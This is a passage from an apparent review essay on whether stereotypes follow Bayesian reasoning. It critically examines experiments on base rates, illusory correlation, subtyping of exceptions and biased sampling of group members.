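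Averaging over many experiments can also hide errors in opposite directions, and the average depends on the materials the experimenters chose. Personal facts will have a larger effect in a study that describes someone beating their child than in one that describes someone returning a faulty toaster.

A better test is to weaken the personal evidence and see whether people rely more on the group, as *In search of gender bias in evaluations and trait inferences* does. Earlier reviews had found that a person's gender has only a small effect on how others evaluate them, possibly because evaluators sensibly considered the other information more useful. Bayesian reasoning would give gender more influence when that information is less informative, but the researchers found no such increase, which the small average effect alone could not have revealed. Participants still used gender stereotypes in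 their judgements, so the small effect didn't mean that they had none.

### Learning that Elizabeth is the doctor

The case for ignoring group membership is clearest when the facts about a person leave no doubt. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) told participants that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other a nurse, without saying which was which. Participants rated who was the doctor on a scale from −3 (definitely Jonathan) to 3 (definitely Elizabeth), with 0 meaning that both were equally likely.

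They also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and names into paired categories. Scores are negative for people who sort faster when "Jonathan" shares a key with "doctor" than when "Elizabeth" does, and positive for the reverse. Cao and Banaji use "implicit belief" for what this test measures and "explicit belief" for what people state on the scale.

Before learning anything more, most of the 574 participants in the first experiment chose a point at or near the middle of the scale, and the average was −0.30. This is a poor estimate. If two thirds of doctors are men and nine in ten nurses are women, a male doctor and a female nurse have a weight of 2/3 × 9/10, or 0.60, while the reverse has a weight of 1/3 × 1/10, or 0.03. The chance that Jonathan is the doctor is then about 95%. The same participants' implicit scores strongly favoured Jonathan, averaging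 −0.43.

Cao and Banaji then told some participants that Jonathan was the doctor and others that Elizabeth was. A control group learned only where the two had gone on holiday. The explicit ratings followed the facts, moving to −2.42 for Jonathan and 2.64 for Elizabeth. On the implicit measure, however, participants who had just learned that Elizabeth was the doctor still associated the job more strongly with Jonathan.

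Three further experiments used the same procedure. The third used invented names, in case participants were reacting to all the Jonathans they had ever known, and the fourth used two men:

| People and jobs | Participants | Implicit score before | After learning that the first person had the first job | After learning that the second person had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan and Elizabeth, doctor and nurse | 574 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.20 |
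| Richard and Jennifer, scientist and artist | 808 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| Lapper (a man) and Affina (a woman), doctor and nurse | 659 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.16 |
| Matthew and Benjamin, scientist and artist | 1,417 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.10 |

Cao and Banaji conclude that implicit beliefs change readily with facts that fit a stereotype but little with facts that contradict it. Their results may have a simpler explanation. Scores usually move towards zero when people retake the test, and in the first experiment the control group's score moved from −0.43 to −0.30. Compared with that group, learning that Jonathan was the doctor lowered the score by 0.13, and learning that Elizabeth was the doctor raised it by 0.10. The two effects were almost equal, but both were small, and participants' scores had started far to Jonathan's side.

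The fourth experiment fits this reading. The two versions of the facts produced scores 0.16 apart, about the same as in the third experiment, but the scores fell on opposite sides of zero because they had started near it.

Cao and Banaji checked for this by looking only at people whose first scores were close to neutral. Among the 81 such people in the first experiment, learning that Elizabeth was the doctor had no more effect than learning the holiday facts. But the 143 in the third experiment responded measurably to the fact that contradicted the stereotype and not to the one that fitted it. These samples are too small to establish that the resistance runs in one direction.

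The scores also do not measure probabilities, as Cao and Banaji acknowledge. A participant with a score of −0.20 may have been certain that Elizabeth was the doctor and still have been a fraction of a second slower to pair her with the word.

Some later experiments reversed the implicit scores. *Individuating Information Can Intensify and Reverse Implicit Stereotypes in Person Perception* (Rubinstein and Jussim, 2019) used two positive racial stereotypes, so that a general liking for one group could not explain the results. Information that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the implicit judgements, and information that fitted the stereotypes strengthened them. In their 2025 review, Rubinstein and Jussim found several other reversals, and studies in which the facts reduced the bias without reversing it. They suggest that the strength or amount of the information may explain the difference,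 but nobody has tested this properly.

Their review also compares implicit and explicit judgements of the same people. In one study, participants read a strong and a weak college application, both from Black students or both from White students. Participants' judgements of the two students differed by 1.0 standard deviation on the implicit test and by 2.3 to 3.7 on direct questions about IQ, grades and competence. Implicit tests may contain more random noise, which could explain part of this difference.

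People can also rely on group membership after the facts have made it irrelevant. Cao, Banaji and Max Kleiman-Weiner asked participants about a charity that chooses its guests solely by whether they are doctors or nurses, and is likely to invite the doctors. Once the profession is known, gender adds no information. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.2 and a female doctor's at 4.4. They rated a female nurse's at 5.6 and a male nurse's at 3.7.

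The three researchers call this base rate intrusion, the reverse of base rate neglect. The ratings are also strange because participants thought the charity more likely to invite a female nurse than a female doctor. Some may have been judging how well each person matched the usual pattern instead of answering the question. The difference between men and women almost disappeared when the researchers stopped mentioning the gender make-up of the professions and of the guest list, and made it clearer which facts were known and which were to be judged. Making only one or two of these changes reduced the error but did not remove it.

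### Base rates that people refuse to use

Most participants' implicit scores suggest they knew that doctors are more often men, but they would not say that Jonathan was probably the doctor. Cao and Banaji attribute this to the principle that it is unfair to judge one person by the statistics of a group. Some laws follow the same principle. American courts have rejected base rates as proof of guilt, and the European Union has banned insurance premiums that depend on gender.

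*People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) examined what people think of someone who uses gender to judge who is more likely to be a doctor. The study told 199 participants that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. Nurses perform some minor operations, so surgery doesn't prove that someone is a doctor, and the man is still more likely to be one. However, 93% of participants said that the two were equally likely to be doctors, and 7% said that the man was more likely. Participants then read about a person who had said that the man was more likely, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent that statement was. The average rating was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

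How wrong the 93% were depends on how strong they thought the evidence was. Suppose the man and the woman are a doctor and a nurse, with the same odds as Jonathan and Elizabeth, 18 to 1 that the man is the doctor. If a doctor is 200 times as likely as a nurse to have performed surgery, the probability that someone who performed surgery is the doctor is over 99.9% for the man and 92% for the woman. Participants who believed that only doctors perform surgery would have been right to call the two equally likely. In a later study, the researchers told 402 participants explicitly that one of the two was a nurse, and 91% still answered "equally likely".

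The disapproval also affected how much money participants in that study gave. They could give any part of 30 cents to the person whose opinion they had read. They gave an average of 10 cents to someone who thought the probabilities were equal and 4 cents to someone who thought the man's was higher.

People don't object to every such judgement. When the man and the woman had each carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. They rated a person who said so as neutral or only slightly bad. Base rates can't fully explain the difference, because the proportion of men is similar among butchers and doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that norms of equality may be stronger for high-status professions.

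In another study, 899 participants estimated probabilities themselves. Each judged either a man or a woman who had performed surgery, and the estimates were higher for the man, as Bayes' rule requires. Cao comments in the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics* that the gap between people's values and their conduct may be wider than they think. Calling this gap hypocrisy would be too strong, though, because each participant judged only one person and could apply the base rate without noticing that they were treating anyone differently.

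Refusing to use a base rate can protect members of a group with a low average, but overlooking one can also harm them. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* describes four experiments with 9,002 participants, who received accurate information about who the top performers were. Suppose that 80 men and 20 women apply for a job and that a tenth of each group is outstanding. Eight of the ten outstanding applicants are men only because men are 80% of the applicants. Participants did not account for group size and underestimated people from the smaller group.

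People who openly defend using racial base rates usually say they want to be accurate. Uhlmann, Brescoll and Machery (2010), in *The Motives Underlying Stereotype-Based Discrimination Against Members of Stigmatized Groups*, doubt that this is often the real motive. They review experiments in which people stereotyped more after a blow to their self-esteem. In one, participants told they had done badly on an intelligence test attributed more stereotypical traits to a gay man, and their self-esteem recovered when they did so.

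Participants generally stereotyped less when they had a reason to be accurate, for example when their pay depended on how well the other person performed. Uhlmann and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotyping doesn't usually come from a wish for accuracy. A Bayesian who paid closer attention would also stereotype less, because better evidence about a person reduces the weight the group average should get.

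Uhlmann and colleagues also surveyed 109 American adults about "Bayesian racism", which they define as the belief that it is rational to discriminate against individuals on the basis of racial stereotypes. People who agreed more strongly with this belief tended to think that some groups should dominate others (a correlation of 0.55) and to feel less warmly towards Black Americans (−0.45), but not towards White Americans (−0.02). They were also slightly less favourable to using statistics in decisions, but that correlation (−0.19) is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. Several survey items asked what people should do, such as whether the police should pay particular attention to certain ethnic groups. Someone could accept the arithmetic of base rates and still reject such a policy, so a low score doesn't show that a person ignores base rates when judging others.

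In a second survey, Uhlmann and colleagues asked students at Ivy League universities about a base rate that counted against them. Elite universities award many high grades, so a high grade from one is weaker evidence of ability. 86% of the students opposed letting employers and graduate schools take this into account, and those who endorsed racial base rates were no more willing than the others to accept this one (a correlation of 0.05).

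## Experiments in which people learn about unfamiliar groups from examples

Participants in the experiments on doctors, lawyers and housewives already had stereotypes of those groups, and the experimenters could not know what evidence these were based on. Other experimenters invent groups, such as "group A" and "group B", so that participants start with no beliefs about them. Participants see a fixed set of members and then describe each group, so the experimenter can compare the resulting stereotypes with all the evidence they were based on.

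### A difference that was not in the examples

In 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford asked people to read 39 statements, each describing a good or bad act by a member of group A or group B. Twice as many statements were about A as about B, but the proportion of bad acts was the same for both groups. The first four rows of the table come from their experiment, and the last two give the predictions of two theories.

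| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good acts shown | 18 | 9 |
| Bad acts shown | 8 | 4 |
| True share of bad acts | 31% | 31% |
| Share of bad acts in participants' answers | 34% | 44% |
| Rule of succession | 32% | 33% |
| Rule of succession with random forgetting | 36% | 40% |

Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, because participants saw a link between group and behaviour that the examples didn't contain. In a second experiment, two thirds of each group's acts were bad. In participants' answers, 66% of A's acts and 45% of B's were bad, so the smaller group, B, looked better. A general suspicion of small groups can't explain both results. Other researchers have found the same pattern with shapes and colours, and with marks on coins.

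Older research found illusory correlations that came from expectations. In a 1967 study, diagnosticians looked at patients' drawings and reported that patients who worried about their intelligence drew distinctive heads, although the drawings showed no such link. A Bayesian could defend some of these judgements as properly influenced by prior beliefs. That defence does not apply to Hamilton and Gifford's participants, who had no prior beliefs about groups A and B.

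### Memory for rare pairings

Hamilton and Gifford's own explanation was that rare things attract attention. Statements about B and bad acts were both rare, so a bad act by a member of B was doubly unusual. Participants would remember those four statements especially well and so overestimate how many there had been.

Some early evidence supported this. Participants recalled more of the doubly rare statements than of the others, and were quicker to assign them to the right group. But Bott (2020) points out in *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* that the stereotype could have produced these results. Someone who already thinks that group B behaves badly will readily attribute a bad act to B without remembering who did it.

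Later researchers used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Participants see the old statements mixed with new ones, and say which they have read before and which group each was about. When they wrongly recognise a new statement, they can't be remembering its group, so their answer shows how they guess.

Suppose they attribute 62.5% of these falsely recognised bad acts to B. Suppose also that, when they recognise a bad act they did read about, they remember its group 20% of the time, whichever group it was, and otherwise guess in the same proportions. They will then be right about 70% of B's bad acts (20% from memory and 50% from guessing) but only 50% of A's. Their memory will seem much better for B, although it is equally good for both groups.

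When Karl Christoph Klauer, Thorsten Meiser and Miles Hewstone analysed experiments with such models, they found no memory advantage for the rare pairing, and the illusion appeared in participants' guesses. An experiment by Van Rooy and colleagues in 2013 is also hard to reconcile with the original explanation. It used four groups of different sizes, the smallest with only two members, both of whom had done something good. Participants still estimated that 38% of that group's behaviour was bad, the same as their estimate for the largest group, where a third of the acts were bad. An especially vivid memory of a bad act can't explain the estimate for the smallest group, because that group had no bad acts to remember.

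### Whether unequal samples justify the difference

Costello and Watts argue that the participants had drawn the right kind of conclusion. If someone sees two people from one population and twenty from another, and none of them has some trait, the sample proportion is zero in both cases. But this doesn't mean the trait is equally rare in both populations, because it could still be fairly common in the one with the smaller sample. If a quarter of people had the trait, a sample of two would contain no cases 56% of the time, while a sample of twenty would contain none 0.3% of the time.

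The rule of succession allows for this, because it pulls estimates towards 50% more strongly when samples are smaller, and so moves the estimate for B further than the estimate for A. This matches the direction of the illusion in both experiments, but the rule puts the groups only about one percentage point apart, compared with ten points in participants' estimates.

Costello and Watts explain the excess by random forgetting. If participants forget four fifths of the statements, they apply the rule to about five remembered acts by A and between two and three by B, and the rule pulls estimates from such small samples more strongly towards 50%. The simulated averages are 36% for A and 40% for B, which widens the gap to four points. No other rate of forgetting makes the gap noticeably wider, because forgetting more pulls the estimates for both groups to 50%. Costello and Watts chose the rate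 to illustrate their idea, and they caution that averaging over participants who differ can also pull results towards the middle.

Even someone who applied the rule perfectly would have little reason to believe in a difference, because the probability that B really behaves worse than A, given these samples, is barely above one half. The direction of the perceived difference also depends on what the observer expects of people in general. Someone who initially expects 10% of acts to be bad, and gives that expectation the weight of ten examples, would estimate 25% for A and 22% for B. The smaller group then seems better because its estimate is pulled further down towards 10%. Gershman and Cikara (2022), in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change*, obtain illusory correlations from a similar model for traits measured on a scale. They acknowledge that experimenters seldom measure the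 prior, so it is unclear how often it lies on the side that their explanation requires.

Bott, Kellen and Klauer (2021), in *Normative Accounts of Illusory Correlations*, object to calling the rule "mathematically correct". The rule gives the average of the frequencies that remain possible, which is the best estimate if large errors matter much more than small ones. An observer who only wanted the best chance of being exactly right would choose the most probable frequency instead. With the same flat prior, the most probable frequency is the sample proportion, which is 31% for both groups, so the illusion disappears.

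The rule applies to inferences about a whole population, and Costello and Watts say explicitly that it does not apply to the sample itself. But experimenters often measure illusory correlation by asking participants how many of the statements described bad acts, or who did what. These questions are about the sample, so the right answer is that the proportion of bad acts was the same in both groups.

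### Inferring a link from the totals

Klaus Fiedler and his colleagues proposed a rival explanation. They suggested that people notice that most of the statements concern A and most of the acts are good, so they associate A with good acts and the rarer group with bad ones. In this kind of inference, called a pseudocontingency, people use only the totals for each group and each kind of behaviour, without considering how often the two occurred together. In a 2004 experiment, participants inferred a link even when they had seen only the totals.

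Totals don't determine how a trait is distributed between groups, but they do limit the possibilities. Hamilton and Gifford's participants saw 26 acts by A and 13 by B, and 12 of the 39 were bad. B could have committed anything from none to all 12 of the bad acts:

| Bad acts by B | Bad acts by A | Share of B's acts that were bad | Share of A's acts that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0% | 46% |
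| 4 (the actual number) | 8 | 31% | 31% |
| 8 | 4 | 62% | 15% |
| 12 | 0 | 92% | 0% |

B behaves worse than A in eight of the thirteen possible divisions and better in four, and the differences can be much larger when B is worse. An observer who knew only the totals and thought every division equally likely should therefore suspect that B behaves worse.

Bott and colleagues formalised this reasoning as the Bayesian Marginal Model. In the model, the observer has a prior over the four combinations of group and behaviour, and updates it on every division that fits the totals. With a flat prior, the model gives 25% for A and 47% for B, a larger gap than participants reported. The gap narrows if the observer starts with a stronger belief that group and behaviour are unrelated.

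### Results that separate the explanations

The accounts differ most clearly when the examples contain a link opposite to the one the totals suggest. Bott and Meiser showed participants the results of two shares. At one time of day, the first share appeared 24 times and gained 15 times, and the second appeared 10 times and gained 8 times. The second share gained more often, 80% of the time against 63%. Participants nevertheless estimated the chance of a gain at 55% for the first share and 47% for the second, and they chose the first more often.

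The rule of succession gives 62% for the first share and 75% for the second, so the second is still the better choice, and forgetting four fifths of the results wouldn't change that. A person who associated the more common share with the more common outcome would prefer the first.

The same reversal occurs with people. Bott describes an experiment in which participants read about members of two groups in two towns:

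| | Good acts by A | Bad acts by A | Good acts by B | Bad acts by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town X | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Town Y | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Group B behaved better than Group A in both towns. But in Town X most people belonged to A and most acts were good, while in Town Y most people belonged to B and most acts were bad. In both towns, participants were more inclined to attribute an act to A if it was good than if it was bad, and their ratings also favoured A.

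Shrinkage can move an estimate for the smaller group close to 50% but not past it. Yet in Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment, 67% of group B's acts were bad and participants estimated 45%. Bott, Kellen and Klauer found estimates on the opposite side of 50% from the true figure in 27 of 49 experimental conditions. They had included only conditions that produced a reliable illusion, so their collection is useful for comparing explanations but not for estimating how common the illusion is.

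Bott and colleagues' own model can reach the wrong side of 50%, but not with a flat prior in this case. With a flat prior, the totals from the second experiment give 73% for A and exactly 50% for B. To get 45% for B, the observer must start out expecting lopsided results, with some combinations of group and behaviour hardly ever occurring. Bott and colleagues let the strength of the prior vary from study to study, which helps the model fit but makes its success less impressive.

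Varying the number of examples is another way to test these explanations. If shrinkage causes the illusion, it should fade as people see more of both groups, but if people use only the totals, it should stay about as strong with ten times as many examples in the same proportions. Gershman and Cikara's model implies that the illusion peaks at intermediate sample sizes, and they report that a 2011 experiment by Murphy and colleagues fits this. That result favours shrinkage, whereas the reversals favour inference from totals. People may well do both, keeping track of who did what while there are few examples to remember and relying on totals when they lose track.

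Consistent with this, illusory correlations grow stronger when people have less working memory to spare or when the experimenter makes the totals more conspicuous. Bott and colleagues regard the inference as boundedly rational, meaning sensible for someone who remembers only part of the evidence. A person who remembers only the totals is using them properly, but the participants had seen the pairings, which often supported the opposite conclusion.

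### When an exception changes the stereotype

In the simplest account of how stereotypes change, known as bookkeeping, every group member a person meets counts equally, and each one who doesn't fit the stereotype shifts it a little. In 1983 Renée Weber and Jennifer Crocker found that the arrangement of the evidence also matters. Their participants read about lawyers, some of whose traits contradicted the stereotype. The stereotype changed more when the contradictory traits were spread over many lawyers than when the same number belonged to a few.

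The usual interpretation is that people set the few very unusual lawyers apart as a special kind, a process called subtyping. Gershman and Cikara explain when this should happen. In their model, people don't take the label "lawyer" as settling which group someone belongs to. They work out the groups from the traits they observe, and have to decide whether each new person belongs to a group they already know or is the first member of a new one. Before they consider the person's traits, the odds are:

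prior odds of an existing group = number of its members / α

The constant α measures how readily the observer creates new groups. The observer multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio for the person's traits.

Suppose an observer has met 20 lawyers, whose sociability scores average 80 out of 100, and α is 1. A new lawyer scores 60. If that score is a quarter as likely in the existing group as in a new one (the likelihoods in this example are invented), the odds that he belongs to the existing group are 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1. Another lawyer scores 10. If that score is a hundredth as likely in the existing group as in a new one, the odds that she belongs to the existing group are 20 × 1/100, or 1 to 5.

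| New lawyer's score | Change in the average if included | Probability of being included | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −1.0 | 83% | −0.8 |
| 10 | −3.3 | 17% | −0.6 |

The shyer lawyer is stronger evidence against the stereotype but changes it less. Ziva Kunda and Kathryn Oleson found this pattern in 1997, when moderate exceptions changed participants' stereotypes more than extreme ones did. The model also reproduces Weber and Crocker's result, because a lawyer with one odd trait is easier to include in the existing group than a lawyer with several. It is consistent with the finding that distracted people revise their stereotypes more, if distraction lowers α by making an extra group harder to maintain.

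The simulations match participants' answers only in direction. Gershman and Cikara didn't fit the model to those answers, and they chose by hand which groupings to include in each simulation.

The model can reproduce other findings that are harder to justify as rational. In 1995 Kunda and Oleson told participants about an introverted lawyer. Participants who also read that he worked for a small firm or a large one revised their view of lawyers less than those who didn't. The extra detail makes him more distinctive, so the model is more likely to treat him as separate from other lawyers. But earlier tests had established that people saw no connection between firm size and introversion, so the detail gave them no good reason to keep the stereotype.

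### Subgroups

People might treat exceptions as a subgroup rather than as ordinary members or outsiders. For example, they might see several similar shy lawyers as a distinct kind of lawyer, who would still influence their view of lawyers in general. Gershman and Cikara represent this with a tree, assuming that each group's traits resemble those of the larger group above it. In their simulations, slight exceptions join the group, moderate ones form a subgroup within it, and extreme ones fall outside the group. Nobody has yet tested that sequence directly.

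When Miles Hewstone and Jürgen Hamberger told participants to sort group members into subgroups by their similarities and differences, the stereotype changed more. It no longer mattered whether the traits that contradicted the stereotype were concentrated in a few members.

People should also create more subgroups for groups they know well, because they have met more members. That may help explain why they usually think of other groups as more uniform than their own. In a 1992 study by Bernadette Park and colleagues, this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of subgroups people had come up with.

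Gershman and Cikara also offer a simpler explanation, in which people underestimate how varied a group is when they have met few of its members. If s² is the variance among N members, their formula for the estimate is:

estimated variance = s² / (1 + 2/N)

With four members, the estimate is two thirds of the observed variance. The formula gives the most probable value of the variance, though the paper describes it as the average. The average under the same assumptions is s² / (1 − 2/N), or twice the observed variance for four members, which would make little-known groups seem more varied. As with the rule of succession, Bayes' rule alone does not determine the bias, which also depends on whether people report the most probable value or the average.

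### Learning about persons and groups together

When an observer watches members of a group, each act is evidence about both the person and the group. In a hierarchical model, the observer estimates both at once. *Stereotypes as Bayesian Inferences* (2026) derives three predictions from such models and supports each with an experiment.

One prediction is that people who see a little of many members will form an impression of the group faster than impressions of the individuals. Someone who sees two acts by each of twenty people has forty pieces of evidence about the group, but only two about each person. Participants in the experiment did form impressions of the group faster, so someone can develop a strong stereotype of a group without being able to tell its members apart.

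In another experiment, stereotypes resisted change when the group members who contradicted them behaved differently from one another. Participants put the contradictions down to individual differences. This reasoning is statistical, because five exceptions are much weaker evidence about a group whose members vary widely. If members typically differ from the group's average on some trait by 5 points, the average of five members is uncertain by about 2 points. If they typically differ by 20, it is uncertain by about 9.

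In the remaining experiment, the exceptions also belonged to a group that participants didn't know. Participants attributed the surprising behaviour to the unfamiliar group and kept the original stereotype. For example, a person who thinks nurses are warm might meet several cold nurses who all come from the same unfamiliar town. She has a firm opinion of nurses and none of the town, so under Bayes' rule her belief about the town should change more than her belief about nurses. If the effects of town and profession add together, and the variance of her belief about the town is nine times that of her belief about nurses, then nine tenths of the total change should be in her belief about the town.

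### When resistance is rational

In all these models, a Bayesian can encounter exceptions to a stereotype and still keep it. Whether a particular person is rational to do so depends on whether they meet the models' assumptions, and real observers may not.

Whether it is reasonable to explain away exceptions to a stereotype depends partly on whether the stereotype was based on evidence. Suppose a woman who firmly believes that nurses are warm meets some cold nurses from one town. She can reasonably blame the town if she has known many nurses, but if she got her belief from television, she may be giving it far more weight than it deserves. She could test her explanation by meeting people from the town who aren't nurses. Until she does, the town's people may be cold or nurses may be less warm than she thought, and her preference for one explanation reflects her prior.

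Another assumption is that the exceptions still count when she predicts what the next member will be like. Spicer and Sanborn (2017), in *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change*, distinguish a rational way of separating exceptions from a heuristic one. Consider an observer who has met 20 lawyers who fit the stereotype and 10 who don't. Three ways of predicting whether the next lawyer will fit it give these results, with one imaginary case of each kind added to every cluster:

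| How the observer treats the 10 exceptions | Predicted chance that the next lawyer fits |
|---|---|
| Keeps all 30 lawyers together | 66% |
| Separates the exceptions, but allows that the next lawyer may be one | 66% |
| Separates the exceptions and considers only the main cluster | 95% |

Sorting lawyers into typical ones and exceptions does almost nothing to protect the stereotype, provided that the observer remembers both kinds are lawyers. The next person will be labelled only as a lawyer, and a third of the lawyers so far have been exceptions. Observers make the error when they forget that the exceptions are lawyers too.

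Spicer and Sanborn tested which of these things people do. Their 116 students read descriptions of 90 lawyers and estimated at intervals how many lawyers in a hundred had each trait. Two thirds of the traits described contradicted the stereotype. The students revised their stereotypes as they read, but somewhat less when the contradictory traits were concentrated in 60 of the lawyers. This difference was clear only in their estimates of the contradictory traits.

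The rational model fitted best, scoring 11,926 on a measure where lower is better, but the model that kept everyone together was very close at 11,929. The model that ignored exceptions scored 11,937. The best-fitting version of the rational model also put each of the 90 lawyers in a separate cluster, so it predicted no difference between the concentrated and dispersed conditions. The experiment is some evidence that people do not simply ignore exceptions, but little evidence that they sort them as the rational model describes.

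A rational observer would also apply the same standard to every exception, welcome or unwelcome. Gershman and Cikara concede that a purely statistical account has most difficulty here. In experiments by Lisa Sinclair and Ziva Kunda, negative stereotypes of a group came to mind when one of its members had criticised the participant, and positive stereotypes when a member had praised them. Gershman and Cikara suggest that some effects of motivation may be rational, since it can make sense to think less carefully when accuracy matters less. That could explain why someone doesn't bother to revise a stereotype, but not why the same person would think better of a group after a compliment from one of its members.

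## Experiments in which people choose whom to meet

Participants in the experiments on invented groups saw only the examples the experimenter chose. In daily life people have more control over what they see. They go back to friendly neighbours and avoid unfriendly ones, so an early impression of a group affects how much more they learn about it. They can draw sensible conclusions from every meeting and still end up with a false belief.

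### Why bad first impressions last

Suppose that members of a group treat strangers well 60% of the time. A hundred newcomers each meet one member, and meet a second only if the first meeting goes well. The table shows the share of meetings that each newcomer would remember as good, and the estimate that the rule of succession would give from the same meetings.

| What happened | Newcomers | Share of good meetings | Rule of succession |
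|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting bad, no second meeting | 40 | 0% | 33% |
| First good, second bad | 24 | 50% | 50% |
| Both good | 36 | 100% | 75% |
| Average impression | | 48% | 52% |

If everyone had met two members, the average share would have been 60%. It falls to 48% because only newcomers whose first meeting went well met a second member. The 40 whose first meeting went badly stay at 0%, although a second meeting would have raised their average to 30%. Exactly 60% of all the meetings (96 of 160) went well, so unusually bad meetings do not explain the lower average.

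In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Jerker Denrell argued that bad impressions last longer than good ones because they make further contact less likely. He used this argument to explain several biases in how people judge each other. Bad impressions are more likely to change when people keep meeting anyway, as colleagues do.

This can happen even when people don't avoid a group completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who sees two results, then ten more if the first two were good on average but only one more if they were bad. Good and bad results are equally likely and equally large, so the true average is zero, but the learner's final average is below zero 59% of the time. A firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a few disappointing ones will tend to underrate that university for the same reason.

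### A Bayesian in the same position

The rule of succession, which is the Bayesian estimate with a flat prior, also gives too low an average, at 52%. Most of that shortfall is ordinary shrinkage toward the prior mean of 50%, because the rule would average 55% even if everyone had two meetings. The other three points come from the newcomers' choices.

Denrell proves that Bayesian learners are unbiased on average in one sense. If their prior matches the actual distribution of groups they might meet, their average belief equals the average of the prior. In the example, the average belief across groups with every rate from 0 to 100% is 50%. But half of the learners would end at 33%, a third at 75% and a sixth at 50%. More of them think badly of the group they met than think well of it, although good and bad groups were equally common. The average is still 50% because the favourable beliefs, which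 rest on more evidence, are further from 50%.

Le Mens and Denrell showed in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) that people who seek good experiences as well as the truth can make systematic errors, even if they process their evidence perfectly and know how their sample came about. One consequence is a preference for groups that are hard to avoid. Suppose the newcomers' own group also treats people well 60% of the time, and they always meet two of its members. Under the rule of succession, their estimates would average 55% for their own group and 52% for the other. Their own group would also get the higher average estimate for any other rate above a third, as long as both groups were equally good. Psychologists had usually attributed favouritism towards one's own group to motives or faulty thinking, but this work shows that it can also come from rational learning.

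### Four equally helpful groups

Denrell's argument concerns bad experiences, but people can also come to see false differences between groups when nearly all their experiences are good. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, used a game set in an invented city with four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, the player asks a member of one group for help with a business and earns a point if that person helps. In the main version, members of every group help 90% of the time.

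The researchers first simulated players who follow a rule called Thompson sampling:

1. For each group, the player works out how probable every possible rate of help is, given the results so far. At the start all rates are equally probable, so the expected rate is 50%.
2. The player draws one rate at random for each group, with more probable rates more likely to come up.
3. The player asks a member of the group with the highest draw.
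4. The player updates the probabilities for that group by Bayes' rule and returns to step 2.

Under this rule, the player chooses each group with a probability equal to their estimate of the chance that it is the best. The rule usually earns good rewards because players explore while they are uncertain and choose more consistently as evidence builds up.

Each group has a 25% chance of being the first choice. If the player first asks a Tufa, who helps, the expected rate of help from Tufas rises to 67% while the rate for the other groups stays at 50%, and the chance of asking a Tufa next is 40%. That chance rises to 50% after two helpful Tufas and 79% after ten, but it drops to 10% if the first Tufa refuses. Since nine in ten people help, the group the player tries first usually gets ahead, and the player has few chances to learn that the others are just as good. The simulated players concentrated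 on one group and rated it above the rest. This doesn't lower their scores, since any pattern of choices earns about 36 points.

Bai and colleagues then ran the game online with 399 people, who earned a cent per point. In the main comparison, 55 of them chose whom to ask, while the computer gave another 45 ten random partners from each group. All then estimated how many times in a hundred a member of each group would help. A second experiment repeated this with 2,005 people and added two conditions in which participants watched a replay of somebody else's game.

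| Condition | Mean estimates, from best-rated to worst-rated group | Average of the four | Typical spread of one person's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, random partners | 93, 88, 83, 76 | 85 | 6.6 |
| Experiment 1, own choice | 86, 67, 57, 42 | 63 | 18.0 |
| Experiment 2, random partners | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 80 | 8.8 |
| Experiment 2, own choice | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 68 | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, exact replay | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 71 | 14.3 |
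| Experiment 2, replay with results shuffled | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 75 | 12.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation of a person's four estimates, averaged over participants. In the first experiment, participants who chose their partners met their favourite group 22 times on average and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. Those who concentrated more on one group gave estimates that differed more from one another.

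### How much of the gap comes from ranking

The means in the table exaggerate the differences people saw, because the researchers ranked each participant's groups before averaging. Participants had different favourites, so without ranking the differences would largely have cancelled out. But ranking would produce a gap even if people reported exactly the proportions they saw. If they met ten members of each group, chance alone would make the proportions differ, and after ranking these would average 98, 94, 88 and 80. That 18-point gap is about the same as the 17-point gap among people with random partners in the first experiment, so those participants' only error may have been to assume that their samples matched the groups as a whole.

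The gap was 44 points for people who chose their partners. Ranking inflates this gap too, and by more, because estimates based on a few meetings vary more. Ranking doesn't change the average of a person's four estimates, which was 63 among people who chose and 85 among people who didn't. In the larger experiment, these averages were 68 and 80. Choosing therefore made people underrate the groups overall, mostly because they underrated the ones they had rarely met.

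Some of the underrating is hard to explain by the sample. If nine in ten of a group's members help, the rule of succession would typically give an estimate of about 79% after five meetings, while participants put their lowest-rated group at 42%. Early refusals explain part of this, since a group that began badly got fewer meetings. Some participants may also have entered a number near 50 to say that they didn't know. But the simulated players, and perhaps the real ones, treated the four groups as unrelated. Someone helped by 20 of 22 Tufas has some reason to expect other people in the same city to be helpful too, and a Bayesian with that expectation would have rated the unfamiliar groups much higher.

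### Watching somebody else's choices

The replays tested whether the act of choosing matters or only what people see as a result. In the exact replay, about 500 participants saw the partners another person had chosen, in the same order and with the same results. Their estimates were slightly more spread out than those of the people who chose, which Bai and colleagues had not predicted. The false differences evidently did not require a sense of control.

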